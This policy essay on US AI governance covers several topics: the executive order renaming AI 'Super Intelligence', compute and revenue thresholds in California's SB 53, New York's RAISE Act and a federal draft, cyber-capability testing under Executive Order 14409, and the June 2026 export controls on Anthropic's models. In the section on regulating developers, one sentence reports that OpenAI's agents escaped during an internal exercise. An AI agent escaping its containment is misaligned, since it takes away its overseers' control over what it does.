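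Agencies have to comply only to the "maximum extent permitted by law." Most executive orders contain similar phrases, so Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reads too much into this one by taking it as an admission that the order may have limited reach.

The order defines Super Intelligence using the 2021 definition of artificial intelligence in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), which is broad enough to include a film recommendation system. Trump's January 2025 order on AI used the same definition (Federal Register, 2025), so the administration has changed the name without changing what it covers.

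Agencies must replace only the terms "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI," so "artificial general intelligence" apparently remains unchanged. People usually expect AGI to come before superintelligence, but under the order AGI would be one possible future kind of Super Intelligence, a category that also includes today's spam filters. The Pentagon's January report to Congress could therefore read strangely.

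### The administration's reasons

Trump announced the new name at the United Nations on September 22, as Josephine Walker (2026) reports in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*. According to Stanciuc, Trump argued that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that the old name implies the tools merely copy human thinking.

This point has some merit, because "artificial" can mean imitation, as in artificial flowers, as well as made by people, as in artificial light, which is real light. The computer scientist John McCarthy used the name "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a workshop at Dartmouth College, and the proposal aimed at machines that could simulate human intelligence.

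The order renames every AI system "Super Intelligence," but its argument for the name is about the newest models. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's claim that the most advanced models now go well beyond copying or automating "discrete aspects of human intelligence." That is a fair description of the best models of 2026, but many other AI systems do automate one discrete task. A bank's fraud detector from 2015, for example, was also renamed when Trump signed the order. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate, and even "aspirational" is generous when the term is applied to a fraud detector.

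Trump polled his followers on Truth Social, his social network, offering two new names and no option to keep the old one. Of more than 50,000 votes, 65 percent favored "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence." Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that technology executives attended a White House summit before the signing and signed a separate accord.

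On December 4, Trump still thought the new name was much more accurate, but he said that "sometimes it might be too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that."

### The 60-day proposal

Trump gave Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, 60 days (until November 28) to propose a definition of Super Intelligence for Congress to enact. Kratsios also had to say whether it should replace the existing definition of AI and recommend how the executive branch should put it into effect.

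No proposal had appeared in news coverage by early December. Kratsios may have delivered one privately, since he was assigned to submit it, not necessarily to publish it. Any proposal would have no legal force until Congress passed it.

Wiley expects the proposal to build on Kratsios's September 23 speech to the UN Security Council. He discussed economic growth, model testing, cybersecurity and the danger that new international bodies would constrain innovation. These policy goals give little idea of which systems he would count as Super Intelligence.

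Kratsios could keep the old definition and change only the name. That would be easy and avoid a fight over scope, but Congress would have to amend a lot of text for no practical benefit. He could instead propose a narrower definition limited to frontier systems, which would fit the order's reasons better and give federal law separate terms for the most powerful AI and the rest. But he would have to decide how capable a system must be, at which tasks, and who tests it. Sixty days is very little time to settle questions that the four senators left open in 2024 and that specialists still dispute.

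A narrow definition would do the most damage if it replaced the old one. If Congress rewrote 9401(3) to cover only systems that outperform people at most mental tasks, a research program under the same chapter might no longer be able to fund software that spots crop disease. The change would also complicate other laws that borrow the definition. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court said that a statute citing another by section number normally adopts the text as it stood when the citing statute was passed. A 2022 law that cited 9401(3) would probably keep the broad definition, while a 2028 law with the same citation would get the narrow one. Adding a second term and leaving the old one unchanged would avoid both problems.

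### A spam filter and a banned machine

A spam filter, like the film recommender, counts as Super Intelligence under the order because it serves a goal that people set and uses a model built from earlier mail to predict which messages are junk.

The same filter falls far short of artificial superintelligence under the Sanders-Casar bill. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, describes the bill as a permanent ban. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, notes that the president's new name for AI was already a technical term.

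| Where the term appears | Term | Does it cover a spam filter? | Does it cover GPT-6 Astra? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Super Intelligence | Yes | Yes |
| Sanders-Casar summary | Artificial superintelligence | No | Disputed |
| S. 2938 | Artificial superintelligence | No | Disputed |
| Usual technical sense | Superintelligence | No | No |

Capital letters, the space and the word "artificial" do not reliably distinguish the president's term for AI from "artificial superintelligence" in print. People often shorten the latter to "superintelligence," and the headline of Giella's article writes the president's term as one word. In speech, listeners cannot hear the capital letters. If an Energy Department official told a Senate hearing that every national laboratory used super intelligence, the person typing the transcript would have to choose a spelling, and the wrong one would make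 a routine remark about AI look like an alarming claim that the laboratories had artificial superintelligence.

Both meanings already appear in the news. The White House has promoted Super Intelligence, the order's name for AI, through a competition for children. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has warned that people could hardly control superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Readers who know only one meaning could misunderstand news that uses the other.

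### How a legal text could go wrong

Renaming AI "Super Intelligence" could not send anyone to prison over ordinary AI such as a spam filter, because the Sanders-Casar bill has its own definition. Courts must follow a statute's definition of a word even when it differs from the ordinary meaning. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), for example, an employee had reported suspected violations of securities law to his managers. Most people would call him a whistleblower, but the Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection for whistleblowers didn't cover him, because the act defined a whistleblower as someone who reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

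Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* shows that the federal definitions of AI and related terms begin with "In this chapter," so they don't automatically apply to the rest of federal law. The order's definition likewise applies only for the order's own purposes, and a president can't use it to change what a word means in a statute.

The risk is greater when a new law has no definition. Suppose Congress required a federal license to operate "superintelligence" without defining the word. A hospital's lawyer who had spent a year reading federal websites might think the hospital needed a license for its appointment software. A court would probably disagree, because judges read an undefined word in context and give it the ordinary meaning it had when Congress passed the law. Since *Loper Bright*, they also don't have to accept an agency's interpretation. But the hospital might spend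 a good deal on legal advice before it found out.

A judge might use the ordinary meaning of "superintelligence" to narrow the Sanders-Casar ban, as the Supreme Court did with "chemical weapon" in *Bond*. But ordinary meaning can change, and that argument would be weaker if Congress passed the ban after the government had spent years using nearly the same word for all AI. One executive order probably won't change how people speak that much, particularly if the next president revokes it.

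The new term is more likely to be misread in contracts, because agencies write new ones all the time and Wiley expects the term to appear in procurement documents. For example, an agency might forbid a supplier to use Super Intelligence to screen job applicants. The supplier, used to the industry's meaning, might assume the clause referred to some future machine and keep using its résumé-sorting software. If the contract cited the order's definition, the supplier would be in breach.

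Without a definition, a court would look at the whole contract and at how people in the trade use the term. If two readings were still reasonable, the court would generally favor the party that didn't write the contract, here the supplier. But a company bidding for federal work is expected to ask about an obvious ambiguity like this one before it bids.

Agency rules have a different weakness, because they may end up with both terms. For example, a Transportation Department rule might require railroads to keep records of track inspections by "artificial intelligence," and the department might later add a paragraph requiring yearly tests of "Super Intelligence." Lawyers usually presume that different words in the same text mean different things, so a railroad could argue that its ordinary inspection software needed records but no tests. The department could answer, with good reason, that the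 president had required the new term. A sentence in the rule stating that the two terms mean the same thing would prevent the dispute.

Wiley also warns that federal terminology may diverge from international standards, state laws and companies' compliance programs. A supplier might have to explain to a contracting officer that its AI policy also counts as an SI policy. This would be more inconvenient than harmful, but large suppliers might have to do it for many documents.

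### California, Congress and the agencies

The day after Trump signed his order, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence," "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal ..." Giella writes that this directly contradicts Trump's order. The two governments will use different terms, but the orders don't conflict legally, because Trump's applies to federal agencies and Newsom's to state ones. Newsom's order is still useful to a state employee who has to answer a federal letter about SI and isn't sure which term to use.

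Trump's order doesn't bind Congress either. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wrote on December 1 that he could "guarantee" that from next year Congress would not call AI "SI". He made an exception for frontier large language models that have met "the high bar of super intelligence" or come close to it. One member can't guarantee how the others will write their bills, but Congress can easily avoid the confusion by continuing to use the words already in its statutes.

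Lieu's exception is closer to the usual technical meaning than the order is, but it would make a poor definition. It leaves open where the high bar is and what counts as close. It also covers only large language models, so it would exclude a superintelligence built another way.

The executive branch has not used the new name consistently. On October 8, Trump posted that anyone who still said "artificial intelligence" was "THE ENEMY," but the White House had not stopped using the term, according to Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026). The White House page containing the fact sheet on the new name had a menu link labeled "Lead the World in AI."

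By early December, Giella found that officials were mostly complying but that several agencies used both terms. The State Department describes Pax Silica, its program to strengthen the AI supply chain, as its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence," but uses "AI" four times further down the page. The Energy Department announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, but half of the 12 projects it listed from its Office of Science had "AI" in their names, including the Multi-agent AI Expert for Subsurface Reasoning and Optimization (MAESTRO).

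Some of this mixed usage may be deliberate. Researchers often name a project before an agency announces its funding, and changing the name afterward would make earlier documents harder to find. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary AI standards, has posted a notice that it is working to add the new term to its communications. Until agencies settle on one term, anyone looking for federal AI policy will have to search for both.

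## Thresholds based on computing power, cost and revenue

A company can count the arithmetic operations used to train a model without deciding whether the model is AGI. Several US laws and bills therefore place duties on developers that use more than a given amount of computing power, often combined with a test of the developer's revenue or spending. They don't mention human-level performance. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations, which S. 2938 also uses.

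Like Montana's 75 mph speed limit, the threshold of 10^26 operations is clear but corresponds only roughly to the danger. The correspondence has probably weakened since the federal government chose that number in 2023, because developers now build models differently.

### How to estimate training compute

Training compute depends mainly on two numbers. One is how many parameters the model has, meaning the internal values that training adjusts. The other is how many tokens it learns from. A token is a short piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The rule of thumb is therefore

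training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, this gives

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

which is 20 percent over the line.

Many developers now use a design called "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only part of the model. Suppose a second model also has 1 trillion parameters but uses only 100 billion of them for any one token. The unused parameters need almost no arithmetic, so with the same 20 trillion tokens the total is

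6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25

or about an eighth of the line. The developer could train this model on eight times as much text and still not reach 10^26. It would probably be less capable than the first model, but the design is popular because it saves much more computing than it costs in performance.

Real models can be even further below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about 1 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them per token. Moonshot reported training it on 15.5 trillion tokens. By the same formula, training it took about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3 percent of the threshold.

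The formula gives only an estimate, but a developer can calculate it before training starts and check it afterwards against records of how many chips ran and for how long. No similar calculation or check is possible for the phrase "a broad range of domains or tasks" in the Sanders-Casar summary.

### A temporary number from 2023

President Biden's order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), brought the threshold of 10^26 operations into federal policy. Its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" depended partly on whether a model was good at, or could easily be modified to be good at, dangerous tasks such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Developers could not be sure of this before training a model, so the order required the commerce secretary to set and regularly update technical conditions for when its reporting requirements applied, and it set interim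 thresholds to use until then.

Developers had to report on any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The drafters evidently thought that a fairly small model could be dangerous if it specialized in biology.

The order also covered large computing clusters, including those that could in theory do 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or 11.6 days. At a more realistic 40 percent of full speed, it would take about a month. The government would thus have learned which large training runs companies were planning and where such runs could happen.

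Companies had to report the results of safety tests and how they protected a model's weights from theft, but they did not need permission to train or release a model. State legislators had already begun to adopt the order's threshold by the time President Trump revoked it, but they left out the commerce secretary's power to change the threshold. As a result, a figure that was temporary in the order is now written into state statutes.

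### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) gives its effective date as January 1, 2026. The law covers foundation models, which it defines as models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A foundation model is a "frontier model" if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer.

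Every developer that uses that much computing power must publish a short report with each new frontier model, on matters such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A developer whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly summarize for the state its assessments of the risks from using its models internally.

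The revenue test spares small companies much of the paperwork, but revenue is a poor measure of what a laboratory can build. A laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no product could train one of the world's most powerful models and have only the lighter duties. The law also counts all revenue, not just revenue from AI, so a supermarket chain that trained a frontier model would have the heavier duties.

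The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains that legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust, by regulation, which developers the law covers. Only the legislature can now change the threshold, but the state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions each year, starting by January 1, 2027. The department must consider three sensible criteria: whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

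### New York's RAISE Act

An earlier version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act used a different financial threshold, based on computing costs. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and at a computing cost of more than $100 million, calculated at average cloud prices. The bill applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models.

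A cost threshold covers fewer models as computing gets cheaper, even if nobody amends it. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training a model with 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost $139 million. If a new chip does twice as much work for the same rent, an identical training run costs about $69 million, and a threshold between those two amounts no longer covers the model. This would keep the law focused on expensive models and spare companies that are only catching up, but it would also exempt models that are as dangerous as those covered earlier, such as one that could help make a pathogen.

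Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that the amendments replaced the test for large developers with California's $500 million revenue test. The amendments also removed the cost test for models. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) defines a frontier model in nearly the same words as SB 53, and the amended act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

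New York's act still differs from California's in some ways. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, rather than 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules and add reporting requirements, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) contrasts with the narrower powers of California's agency. The office can recommend changes to the act from 2028, but its general power to write rules probably doesn't allow it to replace the 10^26 threshold, which is set in the statute. The attorney general's fines, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply only to large developers.

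Davis Wright Tremaine describes both states' laws as possible prime targets for an executive order in which President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard."

| Text | Compute line | Money test | Who can change the line | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | None | Commerce secretary | Revoked January 2025 |
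| SB 53 | 10^26 | $500 million in revenue for heavier duties | Legislature, with yearly advice | In force |
| RAISE Act, original bill | 10^26 | $100 million in computing costs | Legislature | Replaced March 2026 |
| RAISE Act, amended | 10^26 | $500 million in revenue for heavier duties | Legislature, with yearly advice from 2028 | In force from January 1, 2027 |
| Obernolte draft | 10^26 | $50 million in revenue for any duty, $500 million for the heaviest | Congress, with yearly advice from 2028 | Discussion draft |

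### The Obernolte draft and state laws

The draft in the last row, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), dated June 2, borrows much of SB 53. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, worked on it with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would also require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire licensed outside auditors to check their safety practices twice a year, which neither state requires.

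In return, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The draft's new federal duties apply only to frontier models, but its limit on state law applies to any AI model. It defines an AI model as a set of values that machine learning has calculated from training data, which would include those in a spam filter. If a state required companies that build software for reading X-rays to test it on patients of different ages before release, the state could no longer enforce that rule, even if the model needed only a millionth of the computing power that would trigger the federal duties. The draft's frontier rules would not replace the state's requirement.

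Whether a state law survives would depend largely on how the draft defines "development" and "deploy". "Development" covers what a developer does before it deploys a model, including training it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to use, copy or combine with other software. States could still regulate what happens after a company deploys a model. They could also enforce general laws that aren't specifically about AI development, and people could still bring common-law claims such as negligence. The results below are inferences from the draft's wording, since no court has interpreted it.

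| State rule | Would it survive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53's duty to plan how to test for dangerous capabilities before release | Probably not | Testing before release is development |
| SB 53's duty to report an incident with a released model | Probably | The incident happens after deployment |
| SB 53's duty to report on risks from internal use | Unclear | Access for a company's own staff may or may not count as deployment |
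| A rule on how employers use hiring software | Yes | It regulates use |
| A negligence claim over careless training | Yes | The draft preserves common-law remedies |

It is unclear whether the draft covers internal use, because it defines "deploy" twice. Its general definition requires making a frontier model available to a third party, so giving it to employees would not count. The definition in the section on state laws omits that requirement. California could argue that a company deploys a model when its engineers start using it at work, while the company could reply that they are still testing it. Billions of dollars' worth of research happens at that stage, so this is an important question to leave to the courts.

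The draft would give large developers up to a year to publish their first federal safety plan, but it sets no delay for the limit on state laws. For some months, then, a developer might have to follow neither California's requirement for a plan nor the federal one. Both the limit on state laws and the federal duties would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them.

Obernolte introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, with Trahan among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the bill's duties also vary with the developer's size and that its sponsors still wanted to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) says that by December, a revised version from Trahan would not override stronger state laws.

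### Where training compute is a poor proxy

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Obernolte draft all count the computing power used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training reinforces whatever scored well. Critics often object that compute thresholds ignore what developers do after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, but this is no longer true of the legal definitions. The mixture-of-experts model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations could therefore become a frontier model if its developer used another 9 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. A model that its developer kept improving might cross the threshold months after its first release.

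The total computing power used to train a model no longer tracks its ability so closely. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less computing power to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model, because it got more out of the later stages of training. OpenAI doesn't publish the figures, but if the estimate is right, a threshold set between the two totals would have covered the weaker model and missed the stronger one.

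None of these laws counts the computing power a model uses to answer questions or considers the effect of the software around it. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games came from the same trained model, so a customer can get much better results without raising the computing total that the laws count.

Distillation, or training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, is a more serious gap. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described training several small models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its much larger R1. One, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6 percent of the problems from a hard American high-school mathematics contest. The same starting model solved 47 percent when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning instead.

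If those examples averaged 5,000 tokens, which is a guess, one pass through them would take

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 7.7 × 10^20

operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the 10^26 line. At the chip speed and rent assumed above, it would cost about $1,000. New York's original bill did cover models distilled from a frontier model, but only if the computing cost more than $5 million. The amended act has no such clause. One mathematics contest doesn't show that the small model matched R1 in general, and distilled models often have narrower skills. But a narrow skill is enough if it happens to be designing pathogens.

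The cost of reaching a given benchmark score is also falling, by about 13-fold a year according to a September 2026 Epoch AI estimate. Scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop. These are the costs of running models, so they don't directly show how much computing power it takes to train a model with a given ability. A 2024 Epoch study estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that trend had continued, performance that took 10^26 operations of training when Biden signed the 2023 order would take about 4 × 10^24 three years later.

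More models are crossing the fixed thresholds. By June 2025, Epoch had counted over 30 models from 12 developers that it believed were above 10^25, the threshold for the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill. The same year, it projected about ten models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those 200 will be ordinary by 2030 standards, but their developers will still have to file reports meant for frontier models.

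A single threshold can therefore miss small models with dangerous skills while covering large models that are no longer remarkable. Raising the threshold would reduce paperwork but miss more of the small models, and lowering it would have the opposite effects.

One alternative is a threshold that rises as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that a rule covering models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would apply to only about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. That would keep a regulator's workload steady. But a developer might not know whether it was covered, because the answer could depend on a rival's secret training run. A model would also fall outside the rule once a competitor trained a much larger one, even though its own abilities had not changed.

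### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, consider training compute an imperfect proxy for risk but the best available way to decide which general-purpose models deserve a closer look. It is correlated with what models can do, and outsiders can verify it, for instance from a cloud company's records. Developers can also estimate it before and during training, whereas nobody can test a model's dangerous abilities before the model exists.

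They want crossing the threshold to lead to notification and further tests, and the results of those tests, rather than the threshold itself, to determine which safety measures a developer must take. US banks similarly report cash transactions above $10,000. Most of the customers are innocent, and the report is only a reason to look further.

This reply is convincing where crossing the threshold has modest consequences. Under SB 53, the developer of a harmless frontier model loses some staff time. Newsom's record fits this distinction. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, a much stricter bill with the same 10^26 threshold, partly on the grounds that smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same weakness but mostly requires disclosure. The Sanders-Casar pause is harder to defend because it would stop work on every model over its threshold, regardless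 of what the model can do.

A computing threshold is much less useful for screening models that fall below it. A distilled model trained with 3 percent of the threshold amount gets no further review, however dangerous it is. Congress partly addressed a similar problem in banking by making it a crime to split up deposits to avoid reporting requirements. The state AI laws have no equivalent rule against designing a training program to stay just under 10^26 operations. Even if they did, prosecutors would struggle to tell whether a developer was evading the threshold or just being efficient, because every developer wants to use less computing power.

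*On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for fixed thresholds to work well. Heim and Koessler propose updating the thresholds and adding other measures. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the expert group that Newsom set up after his veto, similarly favored compute over other measures of cost but argued that it usually worked best when combined with another metric. This approach depends on legislatures updating the thresholds, but the 10^26 threshold has stayed the same through a presidential order, two state laws and a federal draft.

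### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose instead to regulate the companies at the frontier, identified for example by their annual spending on AI research and development. The duties would cover how a company works as a whole, including how it protects its research secrets and uses models it never releases.

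A hypothetical company might train five specialized models with 4 × 10^25 operations each and use software to route each request to the model best suited to it. The models' combined training would total 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the usual threshold, but no single model would cross that threshold. Under SB 53, the company would have no duties as a frontier developer, even with $50 billion in revenue, unless a court treated the five as one model. A test based on research spending would cover the company immediately.

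A company's budget also changes less abruptly than its engineering methods. Developers still have to pay for computing when they move from larger training runs to more practice, or from practice to longer reasoning. And some dangers arise before there is a product to regulate, as when OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal exercise in July 2026. SB 53 and the RAISE Act already use part of this approach in their revenue tests, but both apply the compute test first.

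The most important objection is that small developers can be dangerous too. California's legislature acknowledged this in SB 53, writing that models from "smaller companies or that are behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that more legislation may then be needed. The California expert group was also skeptical of tests based only on a developer's general characteristics. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach would miss a ten-person company that distilled a hacking model from someone else's, or a criminal group that downloaded one. But a compute threshold would miss most of these cases too, so the objection supports adding a rule more than it supports keeping the 10^26 threshold.

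Spending is hard to count. A carmaker could spend a billion dollars a year on driver-assistance software without building a general-purpose model. If the law excluded that work, companies would have a reason to relabel their budgets, and auditors would have to decide which engineers were doing frontier research. Companies also report spending after the fact, so a new laboratory could raise a large sum and train a powerful model before its first full year of accounts. Legislators could address that by counting planned spending, much as SB 53 counts the computing power a developer "intends to use."

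Companies might also divide the work. SB 53 and the Obernolte draft add up the revenue of affiliates under common control, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by moving its research to a subsidiary. A partnership between independent companies is harder to cover. One could own the chips, another train the model and a third sell it, and each might stay below a spending limit that their combined spending far exceeds.

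A covered company would still have to know which of its systems to assess. Google and Microsoft each run many AI models, and assessing a spam filter for catastrophic risk would have no benefit.

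## Thresholds based on tested capabilities, and who applies them

A compute threshold identifies models that deserve closer examination, which someone must then carry out. Under a capability threshold, a duty applies once tests show that a model can do something specific and dangerous, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network. The Roadmap's chapter on AI risks favored rules of this kind. They don't require a definition of AGI, but they do require a test, a pass mark and someone with the authority to apply both. An executive order of June 2026 gave that authority to the head of an intelligence agency and made the test secret.

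### From a harm to a pass mark

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rulebook for dangerous capabilities, includes a cybersecurity threshold meant to address severe attacks on systems that many people rely on, such as a power grid. The April 2025 version has two levels. A model is "high" if it removes bottlenecks to cyberattacks, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-protected target. It is "critical" if, with suitable tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and write working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra critical.

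Testers can't grade a model on that wording directly, because they can't let it attack a real power grid. They have to choose stand-ins, such as copies of up-to-date browsers and servers on a sealed network. The test is a proxy, as training compute is, but a much closer one, because a model that breaks into a faithful copy of a server could very likely break into the real server.

Then someone has to set the pass mark. "Many" systems must become a number, and so must the number of attempts. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of breaking into a given server each time it tries. A single attempt will probably fail, but in 50 independent attempts the chance of at least one success is

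1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

or 92 percent. An attacker needs to succeed only once, so a pass mark based on single attempts would make this model look much safer than it is. The people running the test also have to decide what software the model gets, how long it may work, and whether to switch off the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. (If they leave the refusals in place, they may end up measuring the refusals instead of the ability.)

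At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends how to respond to the result, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. A critical rating calls for safeguards during development as well as before release. But the framework allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

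A company that writes and grades its own test, and loses sales if the result is bad, has an obvious conflict of interest. Companies also set different thresholds. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* contrasts Meta's framework, which required safeguards only when a model had every ability that an attack needed, with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which might act on partial signs. If a model could do four of an attack's five steps, Meta's rule would not yet apply, but another company might already be holding a similar model back. A government test would at least be the same for every company.

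### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Section 3 of the order, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), creates a category called "covered frontier model" without defining it. Instead, it gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to determine the threshold for the category. The determination belongs to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The director must consult the White House's cyber and science advisers and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. (The wording doesn't make clear whether the director sets the threshold, applies it to particular models, or both.)

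The category has no minimum for training compute, revenue or breadth, so it could include a small distilled model that was very good at hacking. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not cover such a model. The category would exclude a model that could help design a pathogen but had little hacking ability, whereas President Biden's 2023 order included biological and chemical dangers.

Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether an unfinished model would be covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its early release to "trusted partners," and help choose those partners. The order sets no timetable for release to the public.

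Early access is meant to let a bank or utility use the model to find and fix its weak points before criminals get the model. Another section of the order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models "where appropriate." Agencies had 30 days to issue guidance on this, and officials had 60 days to decide which models were covered.

heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* describes the developers as "voluntold." The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes the voluntary structure more literally and warns of gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks.

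The order denies creating any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* repeats this as one of the order's main features. But the clause says only that nothing "in this section" authorizes such a requirement. Officials can still use their powers under other laws, which the order's general provisions preserve, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

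### The export controls of June 2026

On June 12, the department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5. According to Kahn (2026), the ban also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. Export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country.

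Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers. A company that can't check its users' nationality can exclude every foreigner only by excluding everyone, so an order about foreigners also cut off Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers to consider whether they need controls to check nationality.

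Officials were concerned that military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries could misuse Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, 2026). On June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a license was "no longer required" to export the models (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was back online worldwide by July 1 (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). It was not immediately clear what changes or assurances had satisfied the government (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

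The classified benchmark was not due until August 1, so the June action can't have depended on the finished version. Instead, the action identified two models by name. Like the list of controlled drugs, this made clear what was covered, and Anthropic knew exactly which models it had to withdraw. But the drug list also shows chemists what to avoid making, whereas Anthropic's competitors knew only that two models had been too dangerous to export on June 12 and were acceptable on June 30.

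### Licensing in practice

OpenAI's case followed Anthropic's by two weeks. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on June 26 OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organizations vetted by the federal government.

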